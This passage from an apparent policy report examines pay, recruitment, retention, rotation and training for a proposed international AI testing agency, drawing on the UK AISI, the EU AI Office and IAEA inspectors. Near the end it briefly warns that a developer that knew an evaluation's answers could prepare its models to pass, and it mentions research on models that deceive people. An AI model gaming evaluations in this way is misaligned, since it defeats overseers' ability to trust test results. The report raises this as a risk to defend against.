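| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance adds between 63 and 101 per cent to the base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains to applicants that the allowance is ordinary pay, which they can spend as they like. But AISI's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base, so AISI saves about £20,000 a year on someone at the top level. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so AISI can pay an exceptional researcher more without raising their base salary.

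With an allowance on the same scale, the agency's leading experts would earn more than they would on World Bank pay. At level 7, the allowance equals 94 per cent of base salary. The same proportion of a P-5's net base salary is about $97,000, which would bring total pay in Vienna to $254,000. The next table converts each arrangement into the San Francisco salary worth the same after tax.

| Pay arrangement | P-5 in Vienna | Equivalent San Francisco salary | Who must approve it |
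|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | $157,000 | $295,000 | UN General Assembly, with advice from ICSC |
| Scale at OECD level | $198,000 | $390,000 | The agency's member states |
| Scale at World Bank level | $204,000 | $405,000 | The agency's member states |
| UN scale with an allowance at AISI's top rate | $254,000 | $515,000 | General Assembly if the agency joins the common system; otherwise its member states |

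For the 20 leading experts, the allowance would cost about $2 million a year.

It would also be the hardest of these arrangements to defend to the rest of the staff. An evaluator on $254,000 would earn more than any director in Vienna, since D-2 pay stops at about $234,000. The staff federations raised several objections to the UN's much smaller recruitment bonus, and all would apply more strongly here. FICSA feared that candidates would bargain over it, which tends to favour men. CCISUA warned of favouritism. UNISERV did not want richer organisations to outbid poorer ones, and preferred to update job descriptions and grades. One ICSC member pointed out that the recipients on record came from only two developed countries.

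The International Civil Aviation Organization, which reported that more candidates were declining its offers, suggested deciding which skills qualify before making any offers. This would address some of these concerns. The agency could go further and attach a fixed, published sum to each post, so that nobody could negotiate and a Kenyan and an American in the same job would get the same amount. It could also review the sums every two years against what developers pay, and lower them if the shortage eased.

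The UN already departs from equal pay for equal work. The P-5 with a family costs over $40,000 a year more than the single P-5 who does the same job. The federations could fairly answer that family benefits meet a need, while an allowance rewards people who are already well off. But the agency's need for those few experts probably matters more.

Even the allowance would not match a developer's full package. To equal $1 million in San Francisco, the agency would have to pay about $460,000 tax-free in Vienna, where an Under-Secretary-General would receive roughly $264,000. Governments are very unlikely to agree to that, so the best-qualified recruits would still need reasons other than pay to take the job.

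## Recruiting AI researchers for less than companies pay

AISI has persuaded several researchers to leave leading AI companies for a government salary. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI as a research director in April 2024. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became AISI's chief technology officer.

To attract AI researchers, AISI advertises early access to models, plenty of compute, influence on government, freedom to publish and talented colleagues. It can also hire faster than the civil service usually does. Most of the evidence about which of these persuade researchers to join comes from people who took the job. Those who turned AISI down have rarely explained why in public, so the attractions probably look stronger than they are.

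### A purpose and a say in government

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for the move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that competition pushed even well-meaning companies to put speed before caution, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also expected to make more difference at AISI than in a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He consulted many people before deciding, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

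The change also came as a relief to Irving. Safety research inside a company can speed up AI as well as make it safer. He thought such work was often worth doing anyway, but relying on that argument every day made him uneasy. An international agency that does not build models could offer researchers the same relief.

Recruits did get the influence they were promised. In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, chose Leung as his AI adviser. She reported directly to him and split her time between Downing Street and the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). Recruiters now use this connection to attract applicants, and an AISI job advertisement from August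 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offered "direct lines to No. 10".

### Early models, compute and room for research

Irving joined AISI despite expecting it to have less access to models and less compute than a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, an essay about leaving, he recalls thinking that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, which would have deeper access to models and could work on a larger scale. He expected to give up such research to advise on policy.

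He now considers this a mistake. He argues that safety teams in companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent researchers can try others. But he concedes that some experiments are still easiest to run inside a company, such as those that need very large training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models.

Compute and early access to models therefore seem necessary for recruiting good testers, few of whom would take the job without them, but they don't give an agency an advantage over developers, who can always offer more of both. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, according to its *About* page. Its access to models is less secure because it depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies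 had reviewed them, and access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI might have lost some of its testers if the interruption had lasted longer.

The importance of freedom to publish is harder to judge. AISI offers it to applicants, along with the chance to pursue risky research ideas without having to turn them into products. It has also given away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use. No recruit seems to have named publication as the deciding reason for joining. Still, researchers' next jobs depend partly on what they have published, and AISI itself asks for a significant body of research from candidates for its top scientific post. An agency that kept all its results secret would be asking recruits to damage their careers as well as take a pay cut, which would matter most to those planning to stay only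 a few years.

### Respected senior colleagues

Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that a well-known scientist at the top brings in other scientists. They point out that AISI treated hiring from frontier companies as one of its main measures of success. Less than three months after its founding, its staff had more than 50 years of combined technical experience at such companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety at a similarly early stage.

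Fifty years of combined experience may mean only ten people with five years each, but ten people would fill half of the 20 leading posts an international agency needs. The argument is plausible, but the timing does not prove it, because AISI also had money, political backing and a new mission in the same months, and any of these could have attracted the early recruits.

The EU AI Office's hiring is some evidence, however, that good people will sometimes join before the leader does. Before its safety unit had a head, the Office hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. It is unclear whether enough such people will join, and Transformer reported that at least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

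### Fast hiring

AI researchers expect employers to decide quickly. They normally start a job one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission makes sure the British civil service hires on merit after a fair and open competition, a process that usually takes much longer.

The law lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 AISI's department argued that it had to build the team urgently and could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without a full competition if the jobs and the selection process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored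 how AISI used the approvals and publishes the more senior exceptions. Because AISI kept to the conditions, the Commission let it hire more people this way and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

This explains how AISI avoided the usual delays, but it is weaker evidence that hiring quickly helped it recruit people. The Commission does not report how long AISI takes to hire someone, how many people came through the exceptions, or how many candidates AISI lost. One week is the industry custom, and AISI may not achieve it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, which would be difficult to fit into a week.

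The exceptions may also have led to better hires. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, warns in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that well-meant practices such as hiding candidates' names and using standardised panels can make rare technical talent harder to identify. A researcher's reputation and past work are often the best evidence of their skill, and a panel that cannot see the candidate's name may be unable to consider either.

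### Why the EU AI Office found it harder

The EU AI Office lost some applicants to other jobs because hiring took several months in 2025, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told Transformer. The Office also had fewer people to choose from because it required EU citizenship and faced political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule required a balance. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface added that there are few European AI experts. Many go to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

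The citizenship rule allows exceptions, but political opposition can still block a hire. In 2023 the Commission picked an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and critics including President Macron of France objected to her nationality. According to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025), the Commission replied that EU institutions may employ other nationals under certain conditions, but Scott Morton withdrew. The Commission later said that it would prefer a European as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

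The AI Office had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of its safety unit in June 2024 (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024). The Commission advertised for the adviser in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, so a lack of interest was not the main obstacle, but it had still not appointed anyone by May 2025. It took 18 months to choose a head for the safety unit, Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The adviser's post took even longer to fill. The University of Oxford announced that one of its professors, Alessandro Abate, had been chosen as the EU began enforcing its rules on advanced models in August 2026 (*Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). Abate works on methods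 for proving that systems with random behaviour stay within set limits.

By late 2026 the Office had filled its most important gaps, but it was still small for its task. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but its safety unit still had only about 40 people in October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office can also consult 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed in June, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

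The procedure for the enforcement posts planned for 2027 has changed little. The European Commission wants EU citizens who know two EU languages and will work in Brussels. Applicants first register in a database. If their profile fits a vacancy, the Commission may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. An engineer who already has an offer from a company has little reason to wait for this process to finish.

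Uuk found the Office's slower growth puzzling, because the Office had a law to enforce and AISI did not. Since August the Office has also had the power to require developers to give it access to their models, which AISI lacks. Legal power evidently does not attract enough people by itself. AISI had other advantages, including a London location and a starting budget of £100 million, more than twice the Office's. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The evidence is strongest for slow hiring and citizenship requirements, because both ruled out people who might otherwise have joined.

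### Keeping the people who join

AISI has been less successful at keeping its leaders. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). AISI later had three directors within about a year. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott on an interim basis in autumn 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Beaumont returned to GCHQ the following summer, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

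It lost senior technical people too. Irving, by then chief scientist, announced his departure in 2026, about two years after starting. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and planned to found a non-profit for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. AISI lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director, but doesn't say when he left or where he went.

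Pay does not appear to have caused these departures. Among the leaders whose next job is public, none went to an AI developer. Ilott became the director general for emerging technology and AI in the same department. Irving stayed on as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair, so AISI kept some of their knowledge. But the leaders' moves are weak evidence about why other staff might leave. Mid-career engineers have more to gain from a company's shares, and Wallich reports that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff in the British civil service.

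AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate, and its public staffing figures are consistent with both high and low turnover. It had roughly 90 technical staff in August 2025. If they stay two years on average, AISI loses 45 people a year and has to hire 55 to grow by ten. If they stay five years, it loses 18 and has to hire 28. Total staff may have fallen from about 250 in August 2025 to approximately 200 in June 2026, but the two totals may not count the same people. The later figure comes from *Director AISI*, a job advertisement by the AI Security Institute.

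Some turnover comes from the way AISI hires. The Civil Service Commission initially approves an exception for up to two years, its head told government departments in a letter (Stuart 2024). Even for its chief research officer, a post paying at least £230,000, AISI's advertisement sets a minimum stay of only one year, which is not binding (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*).

Short stays do much more damage when hiring is slow. If recruitment starts only after someone leaves, the share of time a post stands empty is

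time to fill the post ÷ (time to fill it + time the new person stays).

If staff stay for 24 months, a post that takes one month to fill is empty 4 per cent of the time. The share rises to 20 per cent if hiring takes six months, and to 43 per cent if it takes 18 months, as it did when the EU was looking for its head of safety. An agency with 20 leading experts would have about one vacancy at any time if hiring took one month, and eight or nine if it took 18. Fixed terms help a little, because the agency knows when a post will become free and can start looking early.

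Departures also risk making the next appointments harder. AISI wanted its chief research officer to lead it jointly with the director. But the directors who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in late November were de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), and Nate Burnikell's career has been in government departments, so the scientific post may still have been empty. In autumn AISI was also inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. If respected scientists do attract others, these are the vacancies it most needs to fill.

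### What an international agency could copy

| What attracts people | Could the agency offer it? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work without commercial pressure | Yes | A rule that it never builds frontier models |
| Respected senior scientists | Yes | Authority to appoint a chief scientist before most other staff |
| Freedom to publish | Mostly | A right to publish in its founding rules, with limits for dangerous details and company secrets |
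| Fast hiring | Mostly | Exceptions to the normal procedure, and someone independent to monitor them |
| Early models and ample compute | Only with others' help | Agreements with developers and a computing budget |
| Influence on government | In a weaker form | Member states that act on its findings |

Irving's argument about coordination applies at least as well to an international agency as to AISI, since AI companies compete across borders. But the agency could not be as close to one prime minister as AISI is. Leung could advise Starmer while helping to run AISI because both jobs served the same government. An international official who also advised one country's leader would lose the trust of the other member states. The agency's scientists would have to persuade a council of governments, so they would have a wider audience but probably get results more slowly. Some candidates would find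 that less appealing.

An international agency would need more safeguards on fast hiring than Britain's AISI did. Open competition protects against favouritism, and governments would want the agency to hire their own nationals. Without supervision, exceptions to open competition could become the easiest way to place them. An outside regulator monitored AISI's use of its exceptions, but the agency would have to create its own. A small panel of outside scientists could approve the types of post eligible for fast hiring and check a sample of appointments.

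Nationality could matter even more. If only citizens of member states could apply, and the United States and China stayed outside, the agency would exclude many of the people who have trained frontier models. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while its other posts follow the stricter civil service rules. An agency of 250 people could likewise open its 100 or so technical posts to any nationality and seek a national balance among the other 150. Governments would probably object, because the technical posts are the ones that give access to sensitive information.

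Requiring security clearance would further reduce the number of candidates. In Britain, the more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. Wallich notes that this can stop foreign experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. An international agency has no government of its own to carry out the checks, so it would probably depend on each recruit's government. That could delay an appointment by months and would let the government veto it. The agency could reduce these problems by requiring clearance only for posts that handle weapons information or other state secrets. AISI similarly leaves some of its roles unvetted.

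Location is easier to change. If the headquarters were in Vienna, the agency could still put most of its testers in London and the Bay Area. DeepMind's London staff could then join without moving, and someone in Irving's position could transfer to California instead of resigning. The UN's post adjustment would compensate staff for much of the higher cost of living. But the testers would live among the people whose models they test, and could go back to a company just as easily.

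## How the IAEA recruits, rotates and trains its inspectors

IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear site's records with the material actually there, often in countries whose governments distrust one another. An AI agency could copy much of how the IAEA prepares them. It should be more careful about copying the IAEA's limit on how long inspectors may stay, because people who had to leave would often go to work for the companies the agency tests.

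### From application to the first inspection

New inspectors typically join at grade P-3, which pays about $108,500 a year in Vienna. The IAEA asks for a bachelor's degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with some specialisation in nuclear technology, and at least five years of relevant experience. Candidates must also write clear analytical reports in English, drive, and be fit enough to work at heights and in confined spaces, according to *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, an IAEA advertisement for the 2023 intake. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, must approve each new inspector's assignment. The same rule at an AI agency would let governments reject individual testers.

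Recruiting and training inspectors is slow. Applications for the 2026 intake closed on 11 June 2025, and training was to run from March to August 2026, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). A successful applicant would start almost nine months after the deadline and finish training nearly fifteen months after it. The six months of training take up a sixth of the first contract, which lasts 36 months.

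Recruits study the nuclear fuel cycle, the IAEA's legal role and the practical skills of inspection. The IAEA tests them before sending them to any facility (Henriques 2016, *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector*). A more experienced inspector supervises their first assignments, and they have a mentor throughout the first year.

After that, inspectors travel for about 100 days a year. On a typical visit to a power plant, an inspector leaves the hotel at six in the morning, drives for three hours, checks the fuel records and then spends several hours in the reactor hall. The work there includes examining seals and cameras and counting used fuel at the bottom of a deep pool. An annual stocktaking at a large facility can take ten people up to two weeks.

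This workload can be used to check the earlier estimate that an AI agency would need 11 site inspectors. Forty visits a year by teams of four make 160 individual trips, or about 14.5 per inspector. If each trip takes a week, each inspector is away for about 102 days a year, almost exactly the IAEA's figure.

The IAEA also reassigns inspectors between divisions that cover different regions, partly to keep them impartial. An inspector who visits the same plants for years may become too friendly with the operators or stop looking closely. Moving people between regions would do less for an AI agency, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. It would have to move testers between developers instead, and with each move it would lose some of the tester's knowledge of one company's models and software.

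### How many inspectors there are

Published counts of IAEA inspectors range from 275 to 385, mostly because they cover different groups. Henriques (2016) gives about 385 "designated" inspectors from around 80 countries. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) put the core group that regularly goes on inspections at about 275. The larger figure probably includes managers and technical specialists whom the IAEA may send to a site but seldom does.

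The amount of fieldwork makes it unlikely that the IAEA lost over a hundred working inspectors between the two counts. Inspectors spent 13,248 days in the field in 2015, more than 14,600 in 2021 and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, over 14,000 in 2023. A more recent heise online headline, *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, gives a number between the two counts, but 275 appears to be the latest official count.

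Those 275 people belong to a department of about 870, so each regular inspector has roughly two colleagues who build instruments, analyse samples, study satellite images or do other supporting work. The earlier estimate for an AI agency included nobody whose main job was to support site inspectors. At the IAEA's ratio, 11 inspectors would need about 24 support staff. That is probably too many, since data centres produce no radioactive samples to analyse, but someone would have to develop tools to check chips and compare developers' declarations with other evidence.

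### Applicants, vacancies and departures

*Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports an average of 142 applications per vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025 for all regular professional staff, including inspectors. Competition for inspector jobs alone has been much weaker. Henriques reported about 250 applications a year for 15 to 25 places, or 10 to 17 per place. The comparison is rough because the years differ and one vacancy notice can fill several inspector posts. Still, an AI agency could easily receive hundreds of applications for a policy job and only a handful from people who have trained a frontier model.

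Despite all the applicants, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 professional posts were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier. The IAEA says budget constraints delayed some recruitment. Over the two years, it appointed 175 people and lost 249, or about 11 per cent of its professional staff each year. At that rate, an AI agency of 250 people would lose 27 a year. It would probably lose more, because company pay would draw people away.

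Slow hiring keeps posts empty even when there is money to fill them. The most detailed figures come from *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012), written for the Joint Inspection Unit, which examines the management of UN bodies. In 2008 the IAEA took an average of 18 weeks to write a vacancy notice and another 45 to get from the advertisement to an approved appointment. By 2011 it had cut the number of steps from 36 to 22, and the two stages took 15 and 23 weeks, against targets of five and 18.

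### The missing Americans and East Asians

The IAEA compares each region's staff with its share of contributions to the regular budget. In June 2025, North America had about 125 professional staff, which was 31 people, or a fifth, below the number expected on this measure. The Far East had about 90, which was 52 people, or more than a third, below its expected number.

Recruitment campaigns have not closed these gaps. In the two years to June 2025, the IAEA held recruitment events in Canada, China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, among other countries. In 2011 the shortfall was 27 in North America and only 12 in the Far East. The Far East's shortfall probably grew partly because China now pays much more of the budget.

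Over a similar period the IAEA greatly changed its balance of men and women. Women held 24 per cent of established professional posts in 2011, the lowest share in the UN system. By 2025 they made up 51.3 per cent of a slightly wider group of staff, and 148 of the 175 latest appointments were women. Turnover gave the IAEA the same chance to change its mix of nationalities, but too few candidates from the missing regions may have been willing to join, or managers may have given nationality a lower priority.

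A nuclear agency can tolerate such gaps because many countries have nuclear engineers. Thirty-two countries operate nuclear power plants (Summerscales, 2026, *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*). The IAEA employs 98 American and 39 Chinese professionals, along with 69 French, 61 British and 44 Russian ones. Even with no Chinese staff, it could find people who understand reactors.

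People with frontier AI experience are concentrated in the United States and China. If the agency's 100 technical staff had the same mix of nationalities as the IAEA's professionals, about nine would be American and three Chinese. The 20 leading experts would include two Americans and perhaps one Chinese researcher. The agency would have to find the other 17 among Europeans, Canadians and others who had worked for American companies or for institutes such as AISI. Finding them may be possible in machine learning generally, but it would be very hard in large-scale training.

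A quota based on budget contributions would help somewhat, since the United States and China would presumably both pay large shares. But the agency could fill both countries' quotas with lawyers and administrators and still have no one who had trained a frontier model. It should therefore count shortfalls separately for the technical posts that are hardest to fill.

Nationality would also affect which models staff could test. If the agency barred staff from testing models from their own country, its Chinese experts would test American models and vice versa, and both governments would probably object. They might more readily accept mixed teams led by someone from a third country, but then the agency would depend heavily on a few people from other countries.

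Location could reduce or worsen the imbalance. Austria, which hosts the IAEA, has 62 professionals on the agency's staff, one more than the United Kingdom. An AI agency with most of its testers in the San Francisco Bay Area would probably recruit Americans easily and have even more trouble attracting Chinese staff.

### The limit on service

The IAEA's statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. Under its rotation policy, professional staff normally leave after five years, or seven in exceptional cases. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a similar limit and allows no exceptions. The IAEA's Director General can offer long-term contracts, which last five years and can be renewed until retirement. To qualify, staff must have excellent records, skills that will remain useful, and jobs in which continuity matters.

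Successive directors general have informally kept long-term staff to about 40 per cent of the total. In November 2011, 54 per cent of the 419 professionals in the Department of Safeguards, where the inspectors work, had long-term contracts, compared with 18 to 29 per cent in other departments. The IAEA has therefore made the most exceptions to its commitment to staff turnover for inspection and the work that supports it.

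Zhang and Inomata set out the policy's costs and benefits. Some would be larger in an AI agency and some smaller.

| Effect of the limit at the IAEA | Likely effect in an AI agency |
|---|---|
| *Costs* | |
| Insecure jobs put off good candidates | Smaller: AI specialists change jobs often |
| Staff may struggle to find work afterwards | Smaller, but the easiest jobs to get may be with developers |
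| Departures disrupt work and take knowledge away | Larger: much skill in elicitation is unwritten |
| Finding and training successors costs time and money | Larger: there are few candidates |
| Loyalty, morale and career prospects suffer | Similar |
| *Benefits* | |
| Newcomers bring recent experience | Larger, if they come from developers |
| Former staff take their knowledge home | Larger for countries with few AI experts |
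| Staffing can change with the work | Larger: the work will change quickly |
| Women and under-represented countries get more openings | Similar |
| Managers can part with weak performers | Similar |

Only 37 per cent of staff answered the reviewers' survey, and most of those who did opposed rotation or wanted to reform it. Most of the government representatives and IAEA officials the reviewers met wanted to keep it. Zhang and Inomata were more concerned about fairness and did not object to the policy itself. They described two equally competent people whom the IAEA needed. Because of the informal cap, one got a long-term contract and the other had to leave, with no convincing explanation.

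Few people left through rotation. In 2011, 5.1 per cent of professional staff retired, 2.1 per cent left when their contracts ran out and 1.5 per cent resigned. Even if rotation caused all the resignations, it removed fewer than 34 people that year. In its latest forecast, the IAEA already foresees 360 departures over the seven years from June 2025. Of these, 277 are retirements and only 83 involve people on their final contracts, though more people will leave as other contracts end.

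Retirement has often worried the IAEA's supporters more than departures for other jobs. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that many senior inspectors would retire within five years. The IAEA had also turned down an expert with unique skills in analysing environmental samples because he was over its retirement age. The United States then hired him as a part-time consultant to the IAEA. An AI agency would have few people near retirement, so departures for other jobs would matter more.

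The limit affects many people besides those it forces out. *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization* (Gallucci and Poe, 2015) surveyed Americans who had returned from the IAEA. One, who had gone there as a junior officer and left early, said that colleagues without long-term contracts put off having children or buying a home. Of the 20 people who answered an online questionnaire, 18 thought they had come back with valuable expertise, but a slight majority felt that their employers did not recognise or use it. More than half spent less than a day a week on nuclear safeguards. A senior official in the survey said that most US federal agencies did not count time at the IAEA towards a career, which suggests one reason why the IAEA is short of Americans. The sample is small and entirely American.

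### Whether a fixed term suits AI

The usual argument for fixed terms is that technical skills go out of date. The IAEA wants its staff to know as much as their counterparts in national laboratories, and regularly hiring new people helps. AI skills go out of date much faster than nuclear ones. Someone who finished a five-year term in December 2026 would have started almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. To keep pace with the field, an AI agency might need terms of about two years.

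However, with short terms, an agency loses more working time to training and vacancies. The next table assumes that a new evaluator needs six months' training, as an IAEA inspector does, and that each post stays empty for 38 weeks after someone leaves, which is how long the IAEA took to fill one in 2011.

| Length of stay | Post empty | In training | Trained and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 27% | 18% | 55% |
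| 3 years | 20% | 13% | 67% |
| 5 years | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| 7 years | 9% | 6% | 84% |
| 14 years | 5% | 3% | 92% |

With two-year stays, the agency would need over 40 per cent more posts than with five-year stays to get the same amount of trained work. Even if posts were never vacant between evaluators, each evaluator would spend a quarter of a two-year term in training. Short terms would make more sense for experienced recruits, who might need much less than six months of training.

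The IAEA's secretariat compared the cost of employing one person for 14 years with that of employing two people for seven years each, and calculated that rotation saved €76,000 overall, or about €5,400 a year. An AI agency could easily lose that saving. Six months' pay for a P-5 in Vienna is about $78,000, so a successor who took half a year longer than expected to become useful would cancel most or all of it.

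A time limit is also a poor test of whether someone's knowledge is out of date, because an evaluator who works on every major release constantly uses the newest models, while a manager can fall behind within a year. The IAEA has not been able to rely on newcomers alone either. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists better knowledge of AI among existing staff as one of 17 top priorities for which it seeks outside help. The agency also wants to attract more recruits from the technology sector.

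The same document lists preserving knowledge despite staff turnover as a continuing need. In 2012 Zhang and Inomata found that some key people left without handing over essential information, which disrupted work and sometimes hurt the IAEA's reputation. An AI agency would be more vulnerable to this problem, because a successor could not learn from a record of test scores which prompts or tools the team had tried and abandoned.

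The strongest reason for an AI agency to hire staff on fixed terms is that the jobs will change. If software takes over reading test records, the agency will need fewer people for that work and may need more to examine models' internal workings. It can make that change as contracts expire, without dismissing anyone.

The strongest reason against fixed terms is that staff might leave to work for the companies they tested. American inspectors who leave the IAEA often go to national laboratories, which do not run the plants they inspected. An AI evaluator's best-paid options would be at the developers. Evaluators who had to leave in a year might hesitate to write a damaging report about a likely employer. A waiting period before joining a company they had tested would reduce the problem, but it would also put off some recruits.

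The agency could instead offer five-year contracts with no limit on renewals, and base each renewal on a check of current skills. For evaluators, the check could be a test on a recent model. Safety-case reviewers and inspectors should probably stay longest, since they need to remember what a developer promised several years earlier. A firm limit might seldom matter, because the agency's best people would leave well before five years if they left as soon as AISI's leaders have.

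### The Los Alamos course

Within their first year, new inspectors spend two weeks at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. They learn to identify and measure nuclear material by the radiation it gives off, without opening the container. Los Alamos started teaching these methods in 1973 with a class of 20, and has run a dedicated course for the IAEA since 1980. Summerscales describes attendance as compulsory for all new inspectors, while the laboratory's own instructors write in *50 years of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program at LANL* (Ruch, Geist and colleagues, 2024) that nearly every one has taken part. More than 1,000 inspectors have taken the course.

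Trainees handle real plutonium and uranium, from depleted to highly enriched, in metals, oxides and other forms. They use the same instruments as in the field, and some of their teachers designed those instruments. Few places can offer this training, especially to foreigners. Marc Ruch, who directs the programme, says that the training laboratory can open at 8:30 and close at 5 without hours of security checks each day.

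Trainees arrive at Los Alamos having learned standard techniques on the IAEA's introductory course. There they change the conditions, for instance by adding shielding, to find out when each technique stops working. The Los Alamos course ends with an exercise in which they receive a list of items and their declared contents, and must decide which declarations to accept.

Bonner, Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses*, explain how the scoring works. The laboratory knows what is in each container. The trainee takes a measurement and calculates the relative error:

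(measured value − declared value) ÷ declared value.

The trainee then compares the new error with the "historical delta", the average size of the error in earlier measurements of similar material with the same method. If the new error is no more than three times the historical delta, the trainee accepts the declaration. Bonner and colleagues used results from five years of courses to calculate these averages, which instructors had previously approximated.

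| What the trainees measured | Average error | Largest error accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment, with a sodium iodide detector | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Uranium enrichment, with a cadmium zinc telluride detector | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| Mass of pure plutonium, with the better of two methods | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| Mass of impure plutonium | 10.7% | 32.1% |
| Mass of uranium in cans | 12.0% | 36.1% |

If an operator declared a kilogram of uranium in a can but had secretly removed a quarter of it, an accurate measurement would be 25 per cent below the declaration. The rule allows a difference of 36 per cent, so the trainee would accept the declaration. The same theft would be obvious at once with pure plutonium.

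If the limit is too tight, inspectors reject honest declarations and have to do more tests. Bonner and colleagues consider a loose limit worse, because inspectors may then accept false declarations and never look again. Their averages come from beginners measuring an unusually wide range of material, and they expect experienced inspectors to do better. In the field, the IAEA calculates separate averages for each facility, method and material.

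The exercise therefore measures each trainee's skill and how reliable the method is when trainees use it. Instructors also learn from the inspectors, who talk about problems at real sites while the instruments collect data. Ruch wants samples of new reactor fuels so that the laboratory can develop training before inspectors encounter those fuels in working plants.

The US State Department pays for the inspectors' course through a programme of technical support to the IAEA. The IAEA itself spends little on training. In 2010 it set aside 0.38 per cent of its regular budget for all staff training, when other UN bodies typically spent about 1 per cent. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists inspector training among the activities for which the agency wants help from member states.

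This arrangement has lasted more than four decades, but the IAEA depends on one government for a course that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Los Alamos has also created a specialised course for China's nuclear authority, so American sponsorship has not made the laboratory unacceptable to everyone outside the US alliance. An AI agency could accept similar help from AISI or a developer, but it should keep the answers to its final exercises to itself, because a developer that knew them could prepare its models to pass.

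## Training AI evaluators where no profession yet exists

The Los Alamos course works because nuclear inspectors share agreed methods and their teachers know what is in every container. An AI agency would have no such course for its recruits. Few people outside the companies that build frontier models test them, and there is no recognised licence to identify the testers who do it well.

### Who tests frontier models today

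*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people at non-profits and government institutes worked full-time on testing frontier AI for safety in January 2026. AISI was the largest group. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models complete long tasks on their own, had 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people, had 15 to 20. These groups have probably grown since, but the 55 evaluators, test builders and reviewers that the agency needs would still be a large share of the field.

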